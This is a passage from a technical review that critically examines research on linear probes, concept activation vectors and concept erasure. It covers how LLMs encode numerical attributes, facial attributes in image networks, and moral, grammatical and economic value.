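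Takagi and colleagues conclude that the models encode birth year more strongly than career start, and population more strongly than area. They suggest that models use more of their parameters for facts that are common in the training text, and that less common attributes get mixed up with related ones.

With 402 people, the standard error of a partial correlation is about 0.05, so the difference between 0.4 and 0.2 is unlikely to be chance. But the two rows for dates aren't independent evidence. If both probes read the same quantity, the birth-year probe's fidelity equals the career-start probe's contamination, because both measure how closely that quantity follows birth year with career start held fixed. The reported levels fit this well. The reversal may therefore mean only that both probes read nearly the same quantity, and that this quantity follows birth year more closely than career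 start.

The match is looser for places. The population probe's fidelity is above 0.7, while the area probe's contamination is reported only as above 0.4, so the two probes probably respond to different mixtures of the two attributes.

### What correlated labels can explain

Takagi and colleagues attribute these results to overlapping subspaces. However, correlated training labels could also produce both the exaggerated correlations and the asymmetry, even if the network encoded the attributes along perpendicular directions.

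In the earlier example with perpendicular directions and a label correlation of 0.8, the one-component PLS probe for a had scores a + 0.8b. These scores correlate with b at 0.94, above the natural 0.8. For area and population, whose natural correlation is 0.57, the same calculation gives 0.81. The probes in the experiment could use more components, which should reduce the excess, but later components are harder to estimate from 1,000 examples. So a correlation above the natural one is not by itself evidence that the directions overlap.

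The asymmetry can arise if the network encodes one attribute more strongly. Let a be career start and b be birth year, both standardised, with a correlation of 0.98. Suppose the activation is a·u + 2b·v, where u and v are perpendicular. The first weight vector for career start is then u + 1.96v, and its scores are a + 3.92b, so the career-start probe responds almost four times as strongly to birth year as to career start. The birth-year probe's scores are nearly the same mixture, 0.98a + 4b.

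If noise lowered the career-start probe's correlation with birth year to 0.90, its contamination would be 0.31 and its fidelity 0.08. This matches the pattern Takagi and colleagues found, even with no overlap between u and v. Their conclusion that the models encode birth year more strongly could still be right, but the stronger claim that the encodings overlap doesn't follow from this pattern.

If label correlation is the cause, contamination should fall when researchers train the probe on people who started work unusually early or late for their birth year. Takagi and colleagues trained each probe on a fixed sample, using only the label for that probe's attribute, so we can't tell from their results whether contamination would fall.

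### When a model has to guess the career start

Partial correlation is also misleading if the model has learned little about the attribute that the analyst holds fixed. Suppose Llama has learned when an actor was born but not when she started working, and estimates her career start by adding 20 years to her birth year. A probe that recovers this estimate correctly reads what the model encodes about her career. But partial correlation holds the true career start fixed, not the model's estimate, so it counts the probe output's remaining correlation with birth year as contamination.

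If the probe's predictions have a correlation of 0.90 with birth year and are related to career start only through birth year, their correlation with career start is still 0.88. Fidelity is then zero and contamination is 0.38. Only one date is encoded in this case, so there aren't two directions that could overlap.

If this explanation is right, contamination should be worst for attributes the model often gets wrong. The asymmetries fit this prediction if career starts and areas are less common in text than birth years and populations, which seems likely. Takagi and colleagues don't report how accurately the models answer these questions, so the prediction remains untested. A direct check would be to hold fixed the model's own answer about career start instead of the true date.

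Imprecise labels have a similar effect. The start of a career is harder to date than a birth. An actor's career, for example, could be dated from her first lesson, role or film. If both probes detect only the general period in which a person lived, birth year will track that period more closely because it is the more precise label, and the career-start probe will seem to be picking up birth year.

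Takagi and colleagues also acknowledge that their method controls for only one other attribute at a time. Holding career start fixed doesn't hold death year fixed, let alone profession or nationality.

### A general sense of magnitude

Another possibility is that both attributes use the general small-to-large scale that Heinzerling and Inui proposed for Llama 2 7B. They would then really share a direction, but not because birth years and career starts are correlated.

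Unlike the other two explanations, this idea predicts that a probe trained on people's dates should also rank places by area or population, with a positive correlation. Correlated labels can't explain such a result because no entity has both a career and an elevation.

Takagi and colleagues find moderate correlations between attributes of people and places, but only for some pairs in the Llama models. The averages in the first table use absolute values, so they don't show how many of the correlations are positive. If activations vary mainly along a few dozen directions, even an unrelated direction will correlate somewhat with many attributes. A comparison with random directions would show how much of the effect this accounts for, but the only baseline is natural correlations.

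If the activation contains the size of the number that the question asks for, asking a question in the prompt should help a probe read attributes other than its own. When a question is asked, the average correlation with other attributes rises from 27% to 36% of the correlation with the probe's own attribute in Llama 3.1 70B, and from 28% to 31% in Llama 3.1 8B, but stays at 26–27% in the Qwen models. Llama might therefore have a general direction that is weaker or absent in Qwen, though the differences are small compared with the spread between pairs.

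#### Predicting an attribute that the probe has never seen

The same group made a stronger claim in an earlier conference paper, *大規模言語モデルにおいて数値属性間で共有されるスケーリングベクトルの解析とその応用* (roughly, "Analysis and applications of scaling vectors shared between numerical attributes in large language models"). Minegishi, Takagi and colleagues (2025) argue there that Llama 3.1 8B has a "scaling vector", a direction that changes numbers of different kinds.

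They used nine attributes with 1,000 training examples each and took the layer 10 activation at the end of the question. Before fitting PLS, they transformed each attribute's labels to be close to a standard normal distribution. This keeps a few huge populations or areas from dominating the fit and puts years and metres on a common scale.

They then trained PLS on all attributes but one and tested whether it could rank entities by the omitted attribute. It could for birth year, death year and area.

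For birth year, this is weak evidence of a general direction, because the training data still included death years, career starts and the years when organisations or places were established. The probe could rank people by birth year using either a direction for dates or a direction for birth year learned from the correlated death years. Training only on attributes of places, with every date left out, would be a much harder test.

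Area is more interesting because population is the only attribute strongly correlated with it. Minegishi and colleagues name only eight of their nine attributes, and population is not among them. If population is the ninth, label correlation could explain this result too.

Training on one attribute and testing on another again worked best for birth and death years. Latitude and longitude correlated weakly with the other attributes and shared no visible direction with them. This counts against a single direction for all numbers, but perhaps not against one for magnitudes, because a northern latitude isn't "more" of something in the way a large area is. Takagi and colleagues later acknowledged that they had not found a single subspace that represents arbitrary numerical attributes.

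Even if two attributes shared a direction, it would be unclear how a change in one translates into a change in the other. Heinzerling and Inui asked whether an activation edit that adds 100 years to a birth date would also add 100 metres to an elevation, or an amount that is comparably large for elevations, such as 1,000 metres. Rank correlations can't distinguish these cases because they ignore the size of changes.

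#### Patching across attributes

Minegishi and colleagues also patched activations along the PLS loadings, using 21 strengths on four tokens at the end of the question. For each attribute, they chose the component with the strongest effect on 30 validation examples and tested it on 100 others.

When asked what year Diana Mosley was born, the unedited model answered 1910. Over the range of edit strengths, the edited model's answers ran from 1848 to 1960 and never reversed direction, unlike the answers about Popper along the first component in Llama 2.

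Patching one attribute tended to change the answers about another when a probe for the first could also predict the second. Birth and death years affected each other, and the birth-year direction affected other attributes relatively strongly. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that the scaling vector may lie close to the birth-year direction.

The directions also change the output, so the transfer between probes is less likely to be only an accident of the regression. Label correlation could still explain these results, because if a probe for death year has learned the birth-year direction from its labels, patching along it will change birth years too. The results also don't show that the direction is general, since the model may just be keeping its facts consistent, as with Llama 2. The comparison experiments by El-Shangiti and colleagues, which Takagi and colleagues cite as evidence that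 models use these subspaces, have the same limitation. Pushing along a direction for dates in general could flip the answers, just as pushing along one for birth years could.

### Irrelevant numbers in the prompt

A shared scale might let irrelevant numbers in a prompt influence the answer. Takagi and colleagues tested this by placing several answered questions before the one the model had to answer. For example, they asked for the area of Sapporo after giving the areas of Anaheim, Yazd and other places, which were all around 130. They used 1,000 questions for each of six attributes.

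The influence is measured as the partial correlation between the model's answer and the average of the example answers, with the true answer held fixed. It increased with the number of examples in all four models and was consistently higher in the smaller model of each family. Prompt layout and example order made no systematic difference. Spreading the example values more widely weakened the influence slightly, but it also made the averages vary less between prompts.

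The numbers in these prompts can be somewhat relevant to the answer. A reader who doesn't know the area of Sapporo and sees several places with areas of around 130 might reasonably guess a similar number. Smaller models store fewer facts, so relying on the examples would help them more. This could produce the difference between model sizes without any confusion between attributes.

Takagi and colleagues then looked for the influence in the activations. They trained a PLS probe on ordinary questions and applied it to the activation at the final question mark of prompts with eight examples. The probe's output correlated with the average of the examples, again with the true answer held fixed. In Llama the correlation rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle, then declined. In Qwen it fell at first, then rose more slowly and had a second peak near the end.

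The number the probe read correlated less strongly with the model's answer than with the examples, and the gap was wider in larger models. Takagi and colleagues suggest that larger models recall stored facts in ways that a few linear directions don't capture, so the shift in the activation has less effect on their answers.

PLS needed far fewer components to detect the influence of the examples than to read the attribute itself, so the examples seem to shift activations along only a few directions. But the examples and the question concern the same attribute, so those directions could be specific to areas or birth years rather than shared with other numbers.

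Minegishi and colleagues came closer to testing a shared scale because they also mixed attributes. In one of their prompts, the elevation of Erie (223) comes before a question about the year Otto Ohlendorf died. If all kinds of numbers shared one scale, higher elevations should lead to later death years. But the clearest effect they report is between birth and death years, where the dates in the examples could suggest which century to guess.

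## Forcing overlapping concepts apart: facial attributes and kinds of value

Takagi and colleagues measured how strongly a probe for one attribute responds to another. Others have tried to remove this overlap by retraining the concept vectors to point in different directions or by deleting one concept from the activations. Whether this helps depends on why the vectors overlap.

### Concept activation vectors

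Researchers who work on image models usually call a concept direction a concept activation vector, or CAV, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. To find the CAV for "striped", a researcher collects a model's activations on striped images and on random images, then fits a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The CAV is the classifier's weight vector, which is the same as the w of a linear probe.

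Kim and colleagues also proposed a score, TCAV (testing with CAVs), for how much a class depends on a concept. For the class "tiger" and the concept "striped", the score is the share of tiger images for which the network's "tiger" output would rise if the activation moved slightly along the "striped" CAV. Scores for CAVs fitted to random images serve as the baseline.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, tested whether a CAV responds only to its own concept. By their definition, the CAV for "red" is entangled with "triangle" if every image with a triangle scores higher along it than every image without one. Few real vectors would meet such a strict condition, so in practice they compared the cosines between CAVs. They generated images of simple objects and trained networks on three versions of the data:

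| Rule for the images | Cosine between the "red" and "triangle" CAVs |
|---|---|
| All colours, shapes and textures combine freely | No positive association |
| Only triangles can be red | Slightly positive |
| Red and triangle always occur together | Almost as high as between two CAVs for "red" |

The cosines track the rule, but they don't show whether the network's encoding directions overlap. If the images used to fit the CAVs followed the same rules, "red" and "triangle" had the same positive examples in the third version, so their CAVs would match in any network.

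The directions for mutually exclusive colours often had negative cosines with each other. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the network has learned that a red object isn't blue, but label correlation alone could produce the negative cosines. Suppose each image shows one object, which is equally often red, green or blue, and the network encodes the colours along perpendicular directions r, g and b. The difference of means for red is then r − (g + b)/2, and its cosine with the difference of means for green is −0.5.

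#### Misleading sensitivity scores

The overlap also changed the TCAV scores. For the class "striped triangles", only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers when all combinations were equally likely. When only triangles could be red, "red" had a high score too.

A very small overlap can cause this, because TCAV counts how often the output rises, not by how much. Suppose the output rises along the triangle direction u and doesn't change along the red direction r. If the CAV for red is r + 0.1u, moving along it raises the output a tenth as fast as moving along u, but in the same images, so "red" and "triangle" get identical scores.

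Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the score for "red" is misleading, because the network made no mistakes on the 2,374 of 5,000 test images that contained striped triangles. But if only triangles are red in the test images too, the network could treat red as an extra sign of a triangle and still make no mistakes. Testing it on images with red squares would show whether it does this.

#### Regular and irregular blood vessels

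They also fitted CAVs to a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, using 70 images per concept. With random images as negative examples, the CAVs for medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate. Using images in which a doctor had marked the feature as absent instead raised their accuracy to 60–75%.

But the CAVs for regular and irregular vascular structures then had a cosine similarity of 0.11, while the "regular" CAV's similarity to every other concept's CAV was zero or negative. Nicolson and colleagues had expected these two to be among the least similar. They suspect that the shared negative examples caused the similarity and consider the resulting TCAV scores uninterpretable.

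A simpler explanation may be that both sets of positive examples show blood vessels and the negative examples show none, so each CAV should contain a component for "vessels are visible". The similarity between the CAVs is a fault only if we want them to represent regularity. Comparing regular vessels directly with irregular ones would give a vector that does.

### Penalising the cosines

In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) retrain all the CAVs together and penalise overlap between them. Their baseline is a variant, the Pattern-CAV, which regresses the activations on the label instead of the label on the activations. For a yes-or-no label, this gives the difference between the mean activations of the two classes, which has the same direction as the first PLS weight vector.

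They stack the CAVs as the rows of a matrix C and minimise

L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

L_CAV is the error of the baseline regressions, and α sets the strength of the penalty. For vectors of length 1, the entries of CCᵀ are the cosines between them, so the penalty is the sum of the squared cosines over all pairs, counting each pair twice. They measure success by each concept's orthogonality, defined as 1 minus its average absolute cosine with the other concepts.

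This measure doesn't separate good vectors from bad ones, since random directions in 512 dimensions would score about 0.96. Erogullari and colleagues therefore also track each vector's AUROC for its own concept.

#### Beards, moustaches and make-up

The main dataset is CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with 40 yes-or-no labels. The networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, had learned only to recognise blond hair. In their last convolutional layers, the baseline CAVs for "beard" and "moustache" point in similar directions, while those for "moustache" and "make-up" point in opposing directions. The 40 vectors form two groups, one for attributes more common in women and one for attributes more common in men, and the label correlations show the same two groups.

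After 300 rounds of training with the penalty, the vectors were nearly perpendicular in both networks. The same happened with artificial birds, for which Erogullari and colleagues had paired each type of beak with one type of tail 70% of the time. In most runs, average AUROC rose at first, then settled slightly below its starting level.

They also tried 21 values of α from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ on CelebA, this time starting from random vectors. When α was between about 10⁻⁴ and 1, the vectors became perpendicular and average AUROC was higher than without the penalty. With larger values, AUROC dropped sharply.

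The average obscures the fact that AUROC rose for some concepts and fell for others. In VGG16, it rose most for "pale skin" and fell most for "young", while "black hair" barely changed. Both the male and the female group included concepts that improved and concepts that got worse.

Erogullari and colleagues attribute the initial rise to training the vectors jointly. Another likely reason is that the difference of means is often a mediocre direction for reading a concept, and turning it away from a correlated concept improves it.

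#### When the penalty finds the right vectors

In the earlier example, the network encodes concepts a and b along perpendicular directions u and v, and the labels have a correlation of 0.8. The differences of means are u + 0.8v for a and 0.8u + v for b, with a cosine of 0.98. If the penalty turns both vectors outwards by the same angle until they are perpendicular, they point exactly along u and v, removing the effect of the label correlation.

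If the labels are uncorrelated and the directions overlap by 0.6, the differences of means are already the encoding directions, but the penalty turns each by about 18 degrees. The new vector for a is a better probe, because its response to b falls from 0.6 to 0.33 of its response to a. But it is a worse edit, because adding it to an activation raises a by 1.19 and lowers b by 0.40, whereas adding u would change only a.

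Requiring the vectors to be perpendicular also doesn't determine them, since rotating u and v together gives another perpendicular pair. In the example with correlated labels, the penalty finds the right pair only because the network encodes both concepts equally strongly. If it encoded b twice as strongly as a, the vector for a would be 18 degrees from u.

#### Adding neckties and removing timestamps

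Erogullari and colleagues tested the vectors as edits with a diffusion autoencoder, which compresses an image into a vector and can generate an image from an edited vector. Adding the baseline CAV for "necktie" gave people a tie, but also a moustache and glasses. The retrained CAV added the tie with less change to the face. The researchers judged this by eye on a few examples.

In the removal experiment, the researchers put a timestamp on 40% of the images of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a new VGG16 would learn to treat timestamps as evidence of blond hair. They also added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. Then they subtracted the timestamp direction from the activations and tested the network on ordinary images and on images that all had timestamps.

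With the baseline CAV, accuracy improved slightly on the images with timestamps but dropped considerably on ordinary images. With the retrained CAV, the network did well on both. For this experiment, they weighted selected pairs of concepts by a factor of 100 inside the square, which multiplies their penalty by 10,000.

Label correlation probably caused the drop with the baseline CAV. Timestamps were 80 times as common on blond people, so the difference of means for "timestamp" would also contain much of the direction for blond hair, which the network needed for its task. The penalty should work best in this situation, because a timestamp has nothing to do with hair colour and the researchers created the correlation themselves, but most pairs of facial attributes are less clear-cut.

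### Moral, grammatical and economic value

Overlap between concepts in a language model can affect the model's answers. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) asked whether models confuse three kinds of good: a good deed, a well-formed sentence and an expensive object.

They started with 17 sentences about actions, from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd, and made two test sets of 68 sentences each. For the first, they wrote four versions of each sentence with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. For the second, they added an irrelevant object at four price levels, such as a cheap or an expensive watch on a nurse's wrist. Human ratings of morality and grammaticality have a correlation of 0.05 in the first set, and morality and price are also nearly uncorrelated in the second.

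Because of this design, the natural correlation between the labels can't explain a correlation between a model's ratings, as it could with birth years and career starts. Cho and colleagues asked about 30 models to rate the sentences from −10 to 10. For six of these models, the table shows how the ratings correlate with the human ratings and with the logarithm of the price:

| Model | Grammar rating with human grammar | Grammar rating with human morality | Economic rating with price | Economic rating with human morality |
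|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

Moral value affects grammar ratings, but the moral ratings of all six models correlate at 0.91 or more with human moral ratings and hardly at all with grammar or price. For grammar, Qwen2.5 7B gave −3.77 to a correct sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water with "retirement saving", which is missing an "s".

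Cho and colleagues tested whether immoral and ungrammatical sentences might both get low ratings because both are unusual. They matched the sentences on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model. The correlation between the moral and grammar ratings in Qwen2.5 7B fell only from 0.46 to 0.40.

The economic result is harder to interpret. The models had to rate the economic value of a sentence, and a model could take this to mean the value of the event it describes. For example, clean water for a village is worth more than the sneakers the donor is wearing. Cho and colleagues compared the economic ratings with retail prices, not with human ratings, so we don't know whether people would have answered differently. The grammar result doesn't have this problem.

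#### Vectors from small contrast sets

They computed a difference of means from the models' activations for each kind of value. The moral vector comes from 48 sentences about good deeds and 48 about bad ones. The grammar vector contrasts sentences like "I go to the store" with "I goes to the store", and the economic vector contrasts objects like a Fabergé egg and a plastic Easter egg. The sentences about shopping have no obvious moral content, so label correlation should be small here too.

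They then projected the test sentences' activations onto these vectors. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between the moral and grammar projections peaked at 0.75 in layer 21. In that layer, the grammar projection depended on both morality and grammar, while the moral projection depended only on morality.

Correlated projections are weaker evidence that two directions overlap than they may seem, because a dominant direction in the activations can make projections onto almost any two vectors correlate. Cho and colleagues checked that the value vectors don't track unrelated attributes such as the size of animals, but this check doesn't rule out a dominant direction.

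The grammar vector also didn't always measure grammar. In most layers of Gemma 2 9B, the number of errors in a test sentence had no significant effect on its projection onto this vector, but the sentence's morality did. In those layers, the vector can't show how the network relates grammar to other concepts.

In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between moral and economic projections changes sign, from 0.37 at layer 9 to −0.80 at layer 17. If the economic ratings came directly from the layer 17 projection, the model would rate objects as more valuable when they appear next to a crime, but it rates them lower.

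#### Flipping the moral direction

Cho and colleagues also changed activations along the moral vector while the model rated sentences. For a vector v of length 1, ordinary ablation replaces an activation x with x − (v·x)v, which removes its component along v. This didn't give reliable results even for moral ratings, so they used what they call double ablation, x − 2(v·x)v, which subtracts the component twice and so reverses it.

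In Qwen2.5 7B, flipping the moral component in the middle layers lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ratings from 0.92 to 0.68. Agreement between its economic ratings and price rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Agreement between its grammar ratings and human ratings also improved, though the effect varied between layers. Ratings of unrelated attributes did not change consistently. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B gave similar results.

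These results show that the moral direction affects how the model rates other kinds of value, but not that it accounts for all the interference. If the model read morality only from this direction, flipping it should have reversed the moral ratings, but the correlation stayed at 0.68.

If the economic rating is the sum of a price part, a moral part and noise, the economic improvement is also too large to come from changing the moral part alone. Price and morality are uncorrelated in these sentences, so reversing the sign of the moral part wouldn't change the rating's correlation with price. Removing the moral part completely would raise that correlation from 0.20 to only about 0.29, given that the ratings correlate at 0.73 with morality. For the correlation to reach 0.55, the price part must also have become stronger relative to the noise. Perhaps the flip made the deed less prominent, so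 the model rated the object instead. The 0.55 is also somewhat inflated because it is the best result over all layers.

#### Base and instruction-tuned models

Companies usually train a base model to predict text, then tune it to follow instructions, often with human ratings of its answers. These ratings could teach the model to treat different kinds of good as the same. Cho and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. They used projections because base models are poor at giving numerical ratings.

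In both versions of all three models, the kinds of value were significantly correlated. In Qwen2.5 7B, the two versions were statistically indistinguishable in layers 16–19. Cho and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning isn't necessary for the effect. They suspect the effect comes from ordinary text, where "good" describes deeds, sentences and purchases.

But they also write that the effect was equal in both versions, which is true only for Qwen. In Gemma 2 9B, the moral–economic correlation differed by 0.58 between the versions at one layer. In Mistral Small 24B, it differed by 1.31, and the moral–grammar correlation differed by 1.07. Correlations lie between −1 and 1, so a difference larger than 1 means the two versions' correlations had opposite signs. Tuning evidently changed how these projections relate to each other, even if it didn't create the relation.

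### Deleting a concept from the activations

Another approach edits the activations, rather than the concept vectors, so that no linear probe can read the unwanted concept. In *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure), Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved that this only requires the average activation to be the same for every value of the concept.

If the average activation is the same for every class, no linear probe can achieve a lower convex loss, such as squared error, than it would by giving the same answer for every input. Within each class, the probe's average loss is at least as large as the loss at its average prediction. Because the probe is linear, its average prediction is its prediction for the average activation, which is the same for every class. Always giving that prediction would therefore do at least as well as the probe.

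For a yes-or-no concept, write δ for the difference of means and Σ for the covariance matrix of the activations. After centring, LEACE replaces each activation x by

x − (r·x)δ, where r = Σ⁻¹δ/(δ·Σ⁻¹δ)

(When Σ has no inverse, LEACE uses a pseudoinverse.) The vector r is the discriminant direction, rescaled so that r·δ = 1. LEACE therefore reads the concept along the best direction for reading it and subtracts it along the difference of means. Projecting out δ would also equalise the averages but would change the activations more. *LEACE* shows that its formula makes the smallest average squared change under any inner product.

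The guarantee covers only linear probes and convex losses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank most of one group above the other once their means are equal. Suppose all negative examples score 0, while 90% of positive examples score 1 and 10% score −9. Both groups average 0, but the AUROC is 0.9.

#### The cost for a correlated concept

Erasing one concept also erases whatever part of the other is correlated with it. In the example with perpendicular directions and a label correlation of 0.8, erasing b the LEACE way means subtracting b(0.8u + v) from each activation a·u + b·v. This leaves

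(a − 0.8b)u

The component along v is gone, as intended. The component along u has changed from a to a − 0.8b, which is uncorrelated with b but explains only 36% of the variance of a.

No other linear method could keep more, because a score uncorrelated with b can covary with a only through this remainder, a − 0.8b. Birth year and career start have a correlation of 0.98, so erasing career start would leave at most 4% of the variance of birth year.

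*SPLINCE*, a later method, is meant to limit this damage. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) gives its two conditions: the activations must have zero covariance with the unwanted concept, and their covariance with the label to be predicted must not change. In the example, the result is (a − 0.8b)/0.36 times the vector u + 0.8v. Its covariance with a is unchanged, but only because the method has scaled up the remainder, a − 0.8b, which still explains 36% of the variance of a.

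The loss is unavoidable if the aim is to stop anyone from inferring b, since a itself predicts b. But it is a problem if the aim is to learn what the network does without b, because a network that reads a along u will now underestimate a whenever b is high. Computing the erasure from a sample in which a and b are uncorrelated avoids this, since it removes only the component along v and leaves a intact. A linear probe can then still predict b from a in the original population.

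#### A covariance penalty in PLS

The PLS variant of De-Diego and colleagues offers a compromise, because its penalty η sets how strongly to avoid the unwanted attribute. They tested it on tables of personal data. The table below shows the squared covariance of the components with the target and with the attribute to be avoided:

| Dataset | Target, η = 0 | Target, η = 1 | Target, η = 10 | Attribute, η = 0 | Attribute, η = 1 | Attribute, η = 10 |
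|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS | 0.472 | 0.452 | 0.308 | 0.065 | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| Adult Income | 0.323 | 0.290 | 0.203 | 0.135 | 0.047 | 0.002 |
| Communities and Crimes | 0.556 | 0.495 | 0.136 | 0.597 | 0.310 | 0.010 |
| Law School | 0.039 | 0.013 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

With η = 10, the covariance with the attribute nearly disappears in every dataset, but the squared covariance with the target also falls, by between 14% (Diabetes) and 95% (Law School). De-Diego and colleagues advise against setting η much above 1. The figures are averages over only three random splits, with standard deviations of about half the mean, so small differences between them are unreliable.

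They also describe a version that suits the separation of concepts better, although they introduce it for fairness. It penalises only the covariance with the attribute that remains after accounting for the label:

cov(t, b) − cov(t, a)·cov(a, b)/var(a)

where t is the score, a the label and b the attribute. A perfect probe for a has t = a. Its covariance with b is 0.8, so the original penalty would punish it. The second version gives 0.8 − 1 × 0.8 = 0 and leaves it alone.

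For any other score w₁a + w₂b, the expression equals 0.36w₂, so it is zero only when the probe ignores b. The penalty also works when the directions overlap, because it then pushes the probe towards the vector that ignores b. The method requires both labels for every sample, and strongly correlated labels leave little signal to estimate, as the factor of 0.36 shows. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* applies a similar idea to erasure, with a constraint that holds separately within each value of the task label.

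### Should different concepts be perpendicular?

All these methods treat the overlap as a defect. Nicolson and colleagues object that some concepts are related. The sky is often blue, so they argue that one shouldn't treat "sky" and "blue" as independent. If the network encodes this relation, perpendicular vectors represent it inaccurately.

The 40 CelebA labels contain stronger examples. They include "goatee" and "no beard", and a goatee is a kind of beard. Lipstick is a kind of make-up. "Straight hair" and "wavy hair" are close to opposites, so vectors that represent them faithfully should have a cosine near −1. Perpendicular vectors would imply that one could make hair straighter without making it less wavy.

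Erogullari and colleagues argue that a layer with far more dimensions than concepts has room for perpendicular vectors. But the existence of such vectors doesn't show that the network uses them. Kozlowski and colleagues found that overlaps between word scales matched human ratings, and that removing correlations from the word vectors reduced the match. Erogullari and colleagues let the user weaken the penalty for chosen pairs, but the user must already know which pairs are related.

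A standard from outside the network can sometimes show whether an overlap between concepts is a mistake. People's ratings of grammar don't depend on morality, so a model that rates a correct sentence lower because it describes a crime is making an error, and reducing the moral influence corrects it. Similarly, in the timestamp experiment, a timestamp doesn't change anyone's hair colour. Separating the concepts helped in both cases, but it made the "young" vector worse at recognising youth, perhaps because the penalty removed part of what makes a face look young, such as the absence of grey hair.

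Most facial attributes have no comparable standard, but a researcher can remove the label correlation and measure how much overlap remains. For example, neckties and moustaches both occur mainly in men, so a researcher could refit the two vectors using only men, with equal numbers for each combination of tie and moustache. If the cosine between the vectors fell to about zero, the original overlap came from the sample, and perpendicular vectors would be right. If it stayed high, the network probably encodes the two attributes along similar directions, and forcing the vectors apart would hide that.
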